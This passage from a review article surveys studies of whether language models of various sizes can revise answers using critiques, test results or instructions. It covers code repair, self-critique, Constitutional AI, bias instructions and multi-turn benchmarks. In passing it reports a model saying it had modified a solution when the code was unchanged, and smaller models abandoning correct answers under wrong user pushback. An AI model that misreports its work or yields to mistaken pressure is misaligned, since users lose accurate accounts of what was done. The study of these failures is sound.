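The feedback helped with some errors much more than others. The table gives the share of failures of each type that the revisions fixed, as a range across the setups that McAndrews tested:

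| Error | Meaning | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NameError | The program uses a name that it has not defined | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| SyntaxError | The text is not valid Python | 100% | 40% |
| TypeError | An operation receives the wrong kind of value | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| AssertionError | A test's condition is false, usually because the answer is wrong | 4–24% | 7–35% |

The syntax figures rest on few cases, so the contrast between undefined names and wrong answers is more informative. For example, suppose the last line of the program for the three lowest positive numbers contained the typo `sum(lts[:3])`. Python would stop at that line and report that the name `lts` is not defined. The message gives the fault and its location, so the model only has to correct the spelling.

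The program's real fault is harder to trace. When a test expects 37 and the function returns 2, Python reports an AssertionError at the line of the test. The function itself runs without crashing, so the error message doesn't show which of its lines is wrong. The model has to infer from the wrong total that the function is including negative numbers, then decide how and where to exclude them.

A human critique of the logic gives the model the diagnosis it lacked, but acting on it still takes more interpretation than fixing an undefined name. For the magic-square program, the model has to reorganise several checks at once. An error message about a name or a missing import usually calls for a single local change, and running the program again immediately shows whether it worked. Fixing such errors therefore tests a narrower skill than responding to critiques of logic. Typing errors may also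 be easier to fix by luck, since a model is unlikely to make the same slip on every attempt.

This helps reconcile McAndrews's results with the view of Olausson and colleagues that error messages usually help little with repair. Their loop stopped on competition problems as well as simple exercises, and a program for a hard problem can run without crashing and still use the wrong method, so they added a written explanation between the error message and the repair. Some models may not benefit even from the plain message. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about code, the DeepSeek-Coder models did no better when they received execution results.

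McAndrews also had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write the first program and the 3-billion-parameter Llama revise it. The pair scored 57.1% on HumanEval, about the same as when Llama did both. McAndrews infers that the reviser matters more than the model that writes the first draft. But Llama saw the original problem as well as the failed program, so it could have ignored Qwen's code and solved the problem from scratch.

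Training on code made a larger difference than the feedback loop. A version of Qwen specialised for code, also with 3 billion parameters, solved 81.5% of HumanEval on its first attempt and 85.1% with error reports. It gained fewer percentage points than Llama, but it had fewer failures to repair, and both models eliminated about a fifth of theirs. On MBPP, the specialised model eliminated about 9% of its failures and Llama about 18%.

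Even an exact error message didn't always help. On two HumanEval problems, every model used the same undefined name and kept using it after Python reported the error. The models also damaged working programs when McAndrews removed the rule that stopped the loop once a program passed. In one run, Llama broke 33 of the 76 programs it had written correctly at first, and the specialised Qwen model broke 19 of 132.

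## Size comparisons at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2023

The code-repair studies mostly tested one model at a time, or compared models that also differed in training. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to put models of different sizes through the same procedure. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2022, and Anthropic published two more by February 2023. In OpenAI's study and Anthropic's first, each model revised its answer using a critique it had written itself. In Anthropic's second study, the models got a general instruction and no critique. So none of the three studies tested how well models use another person's comments.

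### Revising summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The models also learned from human examples to judge whether a summary had a flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise the summary. There were more than 14,000 revision examples, and the researchers left the critique out of half of them so that the models also learned to revise without one. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision added "in the video game Minecraft" and kept almost everything else.

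In the test, each model wrote a summary, then revised it both with and without a critique it had written itself. It could keep the original if it judged the revision no better. The test measured how often the final version beat the original.

Larger models improved their summaries both ways, while smaller models improved little or not at all. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original summary, the small models were especially bad at revising with a critique.

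Revising from a single critique had no clear advantage over revising directly, even in large models. Critiques did help more than direct revision when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. But the model did about as well or better when it put the same effort into writing eight direct revisions and picking the best. The results were noisy, so the study is better evidence that larger models are better at revising in general than that they are better at using critiques.

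One randomly chosen sample from the largest model suggests why selection mattered. A summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights used "principals" instead of "principles". The model wrote five different critiques, all about that word, and two of them proposed nonsense such as adding an "l". A revision could follow the best critique perfectly and still barely improve the summary.

The onset can't be given in parameters because Saunders and colleagues didn't report model sizes. Their five models had different pre-training data, so they ranked the models by loss on the fine-tuning data instead. Du and colleagues later found that loss predicts some abilities better than size does, so loss may be the more meaningful scale, but it can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

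Another difficulty is that the larger models wrote better critiques, so a small model may have failed because it was bad at revising or because its critique was useless. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, later separated these explanations by giving the roles of writer, critic and reviser to different models. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and varied the model size in one role at a time, keeping the other two at 32 billion. On news summaries, the gap between the best and worst scores was 23.4 points when they varied the reviser and 8 points when they varied the critic. On a task about planning meetings, the gaps were 32 and 9 points.

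Yang and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the model changed parts that were already correct. So poor revision, and not just poor critiques, probably held back OpenAI's small models. The comparison is a little unfair to small revisers, however, because they had to improve answers written by a 32-billion-parameter model. Saunders's small models revised their own summaries, which presumably left more room for improvement.

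### Faults that models recognize but don't state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models can tell that an answer is flawed without being able to say why. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries written by a model. In one, the model chose using its own estimate of the chance that each summary had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and severe the critique was, and the summary with the less serious fault was chosen.

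They then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model. Even a perfect chooser can win only 75% of the time if the ordinary summary is a random pick from the same pair. Half the time it is the chosen summary itself, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the chosen summary wins:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34.$$

On summaries, the models' own estimates led to better choices than their critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. So even the largest model apparently recognized faults that it did not put into words, though Saunders and colleagues note that a model may be reacting to writing style instead of to any particular fault. Estimates also led to better choices on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques could outperform estimates partly because only the critiques were checked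 for validity.

The gap on summaries could help explain why a single critique added so little. A model that revises directly can correct any flaw it detects, but its critique may point out only a spelling mistake. If so, these results probably understate how much a good critique from someone else would help.

### Removing harmful content

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used models' critiques of their own answers to produce training data for a harmless assistant. They started with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which strengthens the kinds of answer that people prefer. People had rewarded these models only for helpfulness, so the models readily answered harmful questions. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, one model recommended an app. The researchers asked it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote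 that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer without harmful content, and it advised against hacking the wifi.

To find out whether the critique was necessary, Bai and colleagues skipped it and asked for the rewrite directly. A separate 52-billion-parameter model, trained on human comparisons, scored the revisions for harmlessness. Small models scored higher when they wrote a critique first. Large models also always scored slightly higher with a critique, but the difference was barely noticeable.

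This doesn't mean that larger models are worse at using critiques. The rewrite request already listed the kinds of content to remove, including anything unethical, dangerous or illegal. A large model could probably work out what a critique would have added from this list and its own answer, while a small model may have needed to write down the fault before it could fix it. The scoring may also have hidden some differences between large models, since Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable.

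One example suggests that the 52-billion-parameter model did act on its critiques, even bad ones. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and by the second revision the model's answer said that stealing is unethical and illegal. In its third critique, the model still wrote that the answer should point out that theft is illegal. In its fourth, it wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the next revision dropped the point about the law. A harmlessness score would probably not detect that the model had used the critique. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a control, such as a critique written for another answer, and they report none.

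Critiques helped large models at OpenAI and small ones at Anthropic. The results for large models mostly agree when critiques are not selected. Bai's models used the first critique they wrote, and in Saunders's study an unselected critique had no clear advantage either. The results for small models do differ, plausibly because the tasks were different. A revised summary has to be right about the text, while an answer about shoplifting becomes harmless once it stops giving tips, even if the rest is clumsy.

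Small models can also fail at different steps. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) ran a similar procedure on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing their trained tendency to refuse. Two mostly failed to notice the harm when writing the critique. Llama 3.1 often noticed it but then added warnings without removing the harmful content. Removing refusals damaged some models more than others, so the test isn't a fair comparison of them.

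### Instructions to avoid bias

The figure of 22 billion parameters comes from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested eight Anthropic models, one with 810 million parameters and the others with 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion. They saved versions of each model at several points between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF.

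Each model received a question, sometimes followed by a request such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." In a third condition, the model first wrote about how to avoid bias and then answered. Despite the paper's title, the models had no earlier answer to correct and received no critique. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can follow a general instruction, which is only part of using a critique.

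There were three tests:

| Test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ: questions that invite a stereotype | Bias near zero below 22B, then up to about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 | Less bias in the larger models, with a 43% cut at 175B |
| Winogender: choosing a pronoun for a worker | Correlation of about 0.6 with real employment figures at every size | Lower correlation, but only from 22B upward |
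| Law school admissions | No racial gap below 52B; at 52B, Black applicants about 15% less likely to get a yes | At 52B, Black applicants about 5% more likely to get a yes |

One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that guessed at random between the two people would have an average bias of zero, so a zero from a small model doesn't show that it was fair, only that the instruction had no measurable bias to reduce. The admissions test has the same problem. On both tests, the model size at which the instruction starts to have an effect may be the size at which bias begins, not the size at which models become able to follow the instruction.

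Winogender is better evidence because there was room for improvement at every size. Its score depends on the probabilities the model gives to each pronoun, so it can reflect small changes, and all-or-nothing scoring can't explain why the instruction worked only at 22 billion parameters and above. At 175 billion, the correlation moved in whichever direction the researchers asked. It fell to about zero when they asked the model to avoid stereotypes and had it reason first, and rose to nearly one when they gave it the real employment percentages to match. Much like an unrelated-critique control, this comparison shows that the content of the request mattered.

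A model can also overcorrect. In the admissions test, the 52-billion-parameter model was told to make decisions in no way based on race, but it went from penalizing Black applicants to favouring them.

More RLHF helped on two of the tests. On BBQ, it reduced bias in the largest model even without the instruction, but reduced it most with the instruction. On admissions, the largest model with the instruction was 15% less likely to admit Black applicants after 50 steps of RLHF, treated both groups alike at about 600 steps, and favoured Black applicants by 10% at 1,000. On Winogender, more RLHF made no clear difference at any model size. Every model had at least 50 steps, so the study can't show whether models of 22 billion parameters or more could have followed the instruction without RLHF.

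### Why the reported sizes differ

The four studies, including the GPT-3 word-removal test, differ in almost everything except their interest in size:

| Study | Task | Relevant training | Source of the critique | Score | Effect of size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Delete named words | Plain or general instruction tuning | A program | Exact match | Only 175B did well |
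| Saunders and colleagues | Improve a summary | Thousands of example revisions | The model itself | Wins against the first summary | Only larger models improved |
| Bai and colleagues | Remove harmful content | RLHF for helpfulness | The model itself | Harmlessness rating by a model | Critiques mattered less in larger models |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Answer without bias | RLHF for dialogue | None, only an instruction | Measures of bias | Onset at 22B or 52B |

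The figures of 22 and 175 billion parameters are compatible, because 22 billion falls between the sizes of the two largest GPT-3 models. Anthropic's figure also represents a range, from 13 to 22 billion, because the next smaller model had 13 billion parameters. Bai's comparison shows a benefit that shrinks as models get larger, so it gives no size at which the benefit begins.

Output length would also widen the gap between the onsets, because the model has to reproduce a whole sentence without error in word removal but only has to choose a pronoun in Winogender.

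In the studies where models wrote their own critiques, size affects both the quality of the advice and the model's ability to act on it. The word-removal test gave every GPT-3 model the same correct request, so it better isolates the effect of size on the ability to act on advice, although its scoring was harsher.

Training probably matters too. Ganguli and colleagues used the dialogue format that their models expected, while the GPT-3 prompt may have suited instruction-tuned models poorly. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) later tested similar instructions in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* and found improvements in every model they tried with at least 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest of these, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on BBQ, which they attribute to Phi-3's safety training.

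They also call 3.8 billion parameters the new threshold, which overstates the result. The smaller models, GPT-2 and OLMo, come from other families and were trained differently, so they may have failed for reasons other than size. Phi-3's improvement may also not come entirely from following the instruction. When the researchers told it to give a biased answer, its answers became more biased on questions about religion and physical appearance but fairer on Winogender. Its safety training may have made it avoid stereotypes on that test whenever the prompt mentioned them, regardless of the instruction.

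## Multi-turn benchmarks and small instruction-tuned models

From 2023 on, developers released many downloadable instruction-tuned models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. If instruction tuning teaches models to act on critiques, these models should have been able to do so even though the smaller versions of GPT-3 could not. Early reports were negative, but in later tests that gave models critiques over several turns of a conversation, even models with 7 billion parameters made large gains, although instruction tuning may not be the reason.

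### Early reports of ignored critiques

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), a model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, for up to four rounds. The prompts included worked examples of each step. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved on nearly all of the seven tasks. Vicuna-13B, a model tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT, could write a first answer but often failed to produce a critique in the required format.

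To test whether Vicuna had failed only at writing critiques, the researchers supplied the critiques themselves. Vicuna still often repeated its old answer or made up more conversation instead of revising.

The stronger models failed mostly at writing critiques, whereas Vicuna failed at both critique and revision. In 35 cases where revision did not help the stronger models, 33% of the critiques put the error in the wrong place and 61% suggested the wrong fix. In the other 6%, or about two cases, the critique was good but the model carried it out badly.

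Madaan and colleagues suspect that training on conversations made Vicuna bad at learning from examples in a prompt. If so, an instruction without examples might have worked better, but they don't report testing one, and they give no success rate for Vicuna.

In *MAF*, Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) similarly observed that the small models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna often failed to follow critiques. Their method uses several critics, each looking for one kind of error, such as a missing or redundant step. Most of the critics were OpenAI models, so poor critiques were probably not the cause.

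The length of the feedback may have been part of the problem, because the method joins the comments of several critics and the small models could read only short prompts. Nathani and colleagues therefore kept only the comments that pointed out a problem, which they found distracted the models less, but they don't give scores from before and after the change. They discuss LLaMA, a base model, together with two tuned models, so we can't tell from their remark whether tuning helped.

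### MINT: base and tuned models compared

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much critiques helped 20 models, including base and tuned versions of the same models. The 586 problems came from eight existing tests of reasoning, programming and household tasks. In the household tasks, the model moves around a text simulation and picks up, cleans or heats objects.

In each turn, the model can write out its reasoning. It then either runs some Python code and sees the result, or proposes a solution. It has five turns and may propose two solutions. In the comparison condition, a wrong proposal gets only the reply "Your answer is wrong." In the critique condition, GPT-4 plays the user and comments on every turn without seeing the correct answer. The gain is

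$$\Delta_{\text{feedback}} = SR_5^{\text{feedback}} - SR_5,$$

where $SR_5$ is the percentage of problems solved within five turns. Both conditions allow the same number of turns and proposals, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

| Model | Base: without critiques | Base: gain | Tuned: without critiques | Tuned: gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.3 | +11.9 | 8.7 | +17.2 |
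| CodeLlama 13B | 18.4 | +13.5 | 14.5 | +7.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 28.2 | +14.5 | 17.1 | +10.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.7 | +4.9 | 7.3 | +1.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 14.5 | +8.7 | 11.9 | +5.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 26.4 | +8.9 | 17.9 | +8.7 |
| Lemur 70B | 26.3 | +7.5 | 37.0 | +6.7 |

The tuned LLaMA-2 models had RLHF, and the other tuned models learned from example responses.

Larger base models gained more, but there is no sign of a minimum size for benefiting from critiques. Even the 7-billion-parameter base version of CodeLlama gained 11.9 points. Most of that came from household tasks, where its success rate rose by 41 points, compared with 4.8 points in reasoning and none in programming. With GPT-4's comments, the 34-billion-parameter base CodeLlama solved 84.3% of the household tasks, the same rate as GPT-4 without critiques. Because a critic can name the next move in these tasks, some of the gain may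 come from GPT-4's own skill at them.

In six of the seven pairs, the tuned model gained less from critiques than its base version. With 586 problems, each gain has a standard error of roughly two or three points, so most of the differences could be chance. This is too weak to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that tuning generally hurts the ability to use feedback. For the largest LLaMA-2, RLHF cut the success rate without critiques by 8.5 points but left the gain from critiques almost unchanged.

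The paper also names Lemur as an exception, because tuning raised its success rate. But its gain from critiques fell slightly, from 7.5 to 6.7 points. Critiques closed about a tenth of the gap both before and after tuning.

Wang and colleagues also measured progress without critiques by allowing one to five turns and fitting a straight line to the success rates. For the LLaMA-2 base models, the slope rose with size, from 2.2 points per turn to 3.2 and 5.6. These slopes are a poor guide to steady improvement, because most of the largest model's gain came from having a second turn. Its success rates over one to five turns were 1.9, 19.4, 24.6, 26.4 and 26.4%.

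### Habits from the training data

Some of the tuned models failed because of quirks that had little to do with critiques. The tuned 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama put its programs between the wrong tags on every programming problem, apparently because its training data used those tags. The benchmark couldn't read the programs, and the model's success rate was only 2.2% without critiques and 3.7% with them. The base version's success rate rose from 18.4% to 30.1% with critiques.

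In one conversation, this model had to write a function that detects nested brackets. GPT-4 pointed out that the tags were wrong and that the code checked only whether the brackets were balanced. The model sent the same program again with the same tags. After a second critique, it apologized, used the right tags and said it had modified the solution, but the code was unchanged.

Vicuna-13B tended to put a backslash before every underscore, which makes Python code invalid. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in about 15% of the conversations in a data set widely used to train such models. When GPT-4's feedback objected to the backslashes in a function's name, Vicuna replied three times that it should remove them, and each time wrote them again. It restated the critique correctly, so it seems to have understood the request even though it failed to make the change.

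This habit probably also explains why the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna gained only 2.1 points from critiques, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained 9.0. It affected about 90% of the larger model's programming problems and 87% of its household tasks, but only 11% and 1% of the smaller model's. Both were later versions than the Vicuna in *Self-Refine*, but the smaller model's gain shows that training on conversations doesn't by itself prevent a model from using critiques.

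### What the critiques added

A further experiment tested what kind of feedback helped GPT-3.5 revise its work. Written critiques from GPT-4 on every turn raised its success rate by 15.1 points. The gain was 2.7 points when GPT-4 only labelled each turn good or bad, and 4.1 points when it critiqued only proposed solutions. So the text of the critiques mattered, and so did getting them before the model had proposed a solution. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with the smaller models.

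The gain also depended heavily on the critic. When six other models replaced GPT-4 as the critic, only three helped GPT-3.5, by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Comments from the RLHF version of LLaMA-2 70B lowered GPT-3.5's success rate by 14 points.

### ConvCodeWorld: novice and expert critiques

*ConvCodeWorld* varies the critique more systematically, using 1,140 Python problems. The model writes a program and can revise it up to ten times. It always gets the compiler's messages. The other feedback varies across nine combinations, with results from none, some or all of the tests, and a written comment from a novice, an expert or no one.

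GPT-4o writes both the novice and the expert comments. As a novice, it mostly restates the error messages and may guess at the cause. As an expert, it compares the program with a correct solution. In one example from its instructions, a function sorts a list in descending order when the task calls for ascending order. The novice reports the failed test and says the order is wrong, while the expert identifies the faulty comparison, which uses `<` where it needs `>`.

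The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and at any point in the conversation:

| Model | First attempt | All test results | All test results and novice | Expert, no test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 28.4 | 30.0 | 41.1 | 69.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 28.8 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 |
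| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6 | 46.1 | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 |

Every model improved greatly with the expert's feedback, and in the newer families the gain depended little on size. With that feedback, Llama 3.1 8B solved 72% of the problems it had first failed, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 76%. With test results alone, they solved 13% and 36%. The larger model was much better at diagnosing an error from a failed test, but only slightly better at acting on an explanation. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger model, because the problems it had first failed were probably harder.

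The smaller Llama didn't need more rounds of criticism than the larger one either. The benchmark reports the average of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of the first correct attempt and a failure counts as zero. On problems that a model got wrong at first but later solved, the average is 0.36 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for the larger one. A success on the second attempt counts as 0.5 and one on the third as 0.33, so both models typically needed one or two critiques.

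Size mattered more among the older CodeLlama models, which solved 51%, 57% and 72% of their initial failures with the expert's help. Llama 3.1 8B matched the largest of them with less than a quarter of the parameters. Better training can evidently make up for a large difference in size here, but the main comparison includes no base models, so we can't tell from it which part of the training was responsible. MINT suggests that instruction tuning was not essential, since base models with 7 billion parameters gained from critiques.

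An expert who has seen the solution could also reveal it. The developers found comments that mentioned the reference program in 2.5% of cases, and only 0.1% of comments included corrected code. When they gave GPT-4 the reference program, it solved 97.9% of the problems in one revision, compared with 70.0% after an expert comment. This rules out widespread copying, but an expert can describe a solution in words without mentioning its source, so a model may have received most of the solution after ten such comments.

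There is also no clean control for extra attempts. Scores hardly changed when models got only compiler messages, but a model has no reason to revise a program that already compiles.

### When more feedback hurts

Adding all the test results to the expert's comments lowered CodeLlama 7B's score from 61.7% to 55.2% and Qwen1.5 32B's from 75.9% to 57.1%. Qwen1.5 72B's score rose from 84.4% to 87.2%. The developers suggest that several kinds of feedback at once distract smaller models, much as Nathani and colleagues found with long critiques. But Llama 3.1 8B's score also rose, from 80.9% to 83.7%, so size is at most part of the explanation.

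Training on one kind of feedback can also make a model worse at using another. ReflectionCoder is a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained to revise programs using test results and novice-style comments. At 6.7 billion parameters, it did slightly better than the original with that combination (50.4% against 48.2%) but worse with only the expert's comments (79.1% against 82.8%). The 33-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

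Very small models may fail before they can use a critique. The developers tried DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, but it could not follow the conversation format. McAndrews later got gains from models of about that size with simple error reports, so this failure doesn't show that such models can't use critiques.

### FB-Bench: the same faulty answers for every model

In most of these tests, each model revises its own work, so a stronger model starts from a better draft. *FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead gives every model the same prewritten answers. It has 591 conversations in Chinese, on subjects from mathematics to translation. GPT-4o drafted most of the users' comments, and human annotators revised them. GPT-4o also scored each reply against a checklist whose weights add up to 1.

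One problem is how long a monkey takes to climb a 20-metre tree if it climbs 3 metres every minute and then slips back 2. The right answer is 18 minutes, because the monkey is at 17 metres after 17 minutes and reaches the top on its next climb. The prewritten answer is that it gets there in the 20th minute. The user asks whether the monkey will still slide down after reaching the top.

One model agreed that the monkey would not slip after the last climb, then calculated 19 minutes and 20 seconds. It scored 0.5, with 0.3 for recognizing that the monkey doesn't slip and 0.2 for stating that it gains 1 metre a minute. The prewritten answer already gave the 1 metre a minute, so a model could earn that 0.2 without using the critique. Li and colleagues also don't report a run without critiques, so their scores measure the quality of the reply more than critique use.

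Some conversations start from a faulty answer and a valid comment. Others start from a good answer that the user wrongly challenges or tries to change, and the model should stand by it. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Correcting a faulty answer | Keeping a good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 | 52.7 |
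| Gemma 2 9B | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 48.6 | 51.2 |

Within each family, the larger model was better at correcting faulty answers, but the differences between families were often greater. Qwen2.5 7B beat both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Skill in Chinese may explain some of this.

The two Llama models differ by only about three points in correction, and the real difference may be smaller. Li and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model as one of three filters and discarded every conversation in which all three got full marks. This filtering would have lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score more than the larger model's. The gap was much wider when the user was wrong, so the smaller Llama often changed its answer when it should not have.

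Scores also varied with the type of comment. The top four models all scored above 80 when the user hinted at how to solve the problem. Weaker models had particular trouble correcting errors of logic, even after a comment. Correcting these errors still requires the model to redo the reasoning, so a low score may reflect weak base capability.

### Losing track of a conversation

Small models may also do badly in these tests because they handle multi-turn conversations poorly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests models on conversations in which users change their requests. Such a change is similar to a critique, but the model's earlier answer may not have been wrong. On mathematics tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 86% in a single turn, 54% over several turns, and 50% over several turns with a revised request. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89%, 50% and 47% in the same three settings.

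So most of the loss appeared before the user changed anything. If the same happens with critiques, a multi-turn benchmark will understate how well a small model can use a critique given in the same prompt as the task and the faulty output. These two models come from different generations, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Simulated users as critics

MINT and ConvCodeWorld use a model as the critic because human critics are slow and expensive. MINT reports that its annotators took 96 seconds on average to write one comment. ConvCodeWorld estimates that GPT-4o's comments cost about 1.5% as much as human ones.

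Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with ones that two people wrote for 113 conversations. Two other people then judged which comment was more helpful. They preferred GPT-4's in 55% of cases and the human's in 9%, and rated the rest equal. GPT-3.5 solved a similar share of the problems after either kind of comment, 33.6% with GPT-4's and 32.7% with a person's.

This makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for an annotator, but not for every human critic. Olausson and colleagues found human critiques more useful than GPT-4's, but there GPT-4 was criticizing its own failed programs, which it may not have known how to fix. In MINT it mostly criticized weaker models. Its comments on its own work didn't help, and its success rate went from 69.5% to 68.8%.

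Ordinary users may give less helpful feedback than GPT-4o does when it simulates an expert. In *ConvCodeWorld*, two evaluators rated 55% of GPT-4o's simulated expert comments as helpful, against 35% of comments from real ChatGPT conversations. They thought only 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones sounded like a human expert. The high scores with expert critiques therefore better reflect what a small model can do with very good advice than what it does in everyday use.

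In October 2025, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found no benchmark that systematically checked whether simulated users are good stand-ins for people. Two studies have since checked this using τ-bench, which tests how well a model handles customers' requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous. Models succeeded more often with them than with people.

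*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made models look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Customers making requests differ from critics of a draft, so these errors may differ in size or even direction when users give critiques. The missing ambiguity is the most relevant finding for small models. Llama 3.1 8B came close to the 70-billion-parameter version when an expert explained the fault, but fell far behind when it had to work out the fault from test results. A vague comment from a real user also leaves the model to work out more of the fault itself.

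## RefineBench: 34 models given checklists of their faults

MINT and ConvCodeWorld mostly used programming tasks and problems with one right answer. In 2025, Lee and colleagues built RefineBench from more varied tasks, including law essays and mathematical proofs, and tested 34 models on it. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-5 and other commercial systems. Each critique lists the requirements that the model's last answer failed to meet.

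### From checklist to critique

The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Most are in mathematics (321), the humanities and social sciences (185), statistics (163) and law (142). The problems come from essay tests at three South Korean universities, the California bar exam, Stanford University and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer, with 9.9 questions on average. The institutions wrote some of these checklists. For most problems, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a checklist from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers corrected it. GPT-4.1 then graded the reference answers, and the researchers dropped the 1.1% of items that the reference answers failed. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

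A model answers a problem, and GPT-4.1 marks each checklist item yes or no. The failed items, reworded as requirements, become the critique. For example, "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…". The model then revises its answer, up to four times, for a maximum of five turns.

If an answer meets $N_c$ of its $N$ items at turn $t$, its two scores are

$$\text{Acc}_t = 100\times\frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{Pass}_t = \begin{cases}100 & \text{if } N_c = N,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

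both averaged over all problems. Pass is the main score. Like exact match, it gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

### The marble problem

One mathematics problem concerns a marble that starts at bin 0 in an endless row of numbered bins. Every second it jumps $i$ bins to the left or right with probability $(1/3)^{|i|}$. It escapes if it lands in bin 2025 and melts if it lands in bin 2024. The task is to find the probability that it escapes, given that it eventually escapes or melts.

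The answer isn't 1/4, because the marble can jump over both bins and come back from the other side, where bin 2025 is closer. The 1/4 counts only direct jumps from bin 2023, which land in bin 2024 with probability 1/3 and in bin 2025 with probability 1/9, making melting three times as likely.

The full solution uses two unknowns, the probability $a$ of escaping from any bin up to 2023 and the probability $b$ of escaping from any bin from 2026 on. Each probability is the same for every bin on its side, because each extra bin of distance cuts the chance of a jump by the same factor. However far away the marble starts, the odds of where it first lands beyond bin 2023 are therefore the same. From bin 2023, half of all jumps go left, 1/3 hit bin 2024, 1/9 hit bin 2025, and the remaining 1/18 go past both. The same reasoning applies from bin 2026, so

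$$a = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{18} b, \qquad b = \tfrac12 b + \tfrac13 + \tfrac1{18} a,$$

which gives $a = 3/10$ and $b = 7/10$. The marble starts at bin 0, so the answer is 3/10.

This problem's checklist has seven items. The answer should define a function for the probability of escape, relate its values to each other, use the right jump probabilities, recognize that the function is linear or constant away from the two special bins, set up and solve equations for both sides, get the right result from them, and state it clearly.

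If a model answered 1/4, it would probably fail the item about equations for both sides. The critique would then include that item's hint, "e.g., for bins ≤2023 and ≥2026", which points to the side the model overlooked. The model would still have to write and solve the equations, because no item contains the number 3/10.

Other checklists reveal much more or much less of the answer. A biology question asks which three of eight groups of species and traits belong together, and one checklist item includes the answer, "1, 4, and 8". A chess question gives only the moves of a game and asks who played White. The critique can tell the model to identify the player correctly, but that helps only if the model recognizes the game as one of Magnus Carlsen's. So a revision can succeed because the model copied an answer, followed a plan or guessed better the second time.

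The checklists also favour the reference answer's method. For example, a model that found 3/10 by simulation would fail several items even though its answer was correct. Some of the improvement after a critique therefore likely comes from models learning what the checklist requires.

### Scores by size

The table gives Pass scores for two groups of models. DeepSeek made the "R1-distilled" models by training Qwen and Llama models on text from R1, its large reasoning model, so they learned to reason at length by imitation. The last two columns are both for the fifth turn.

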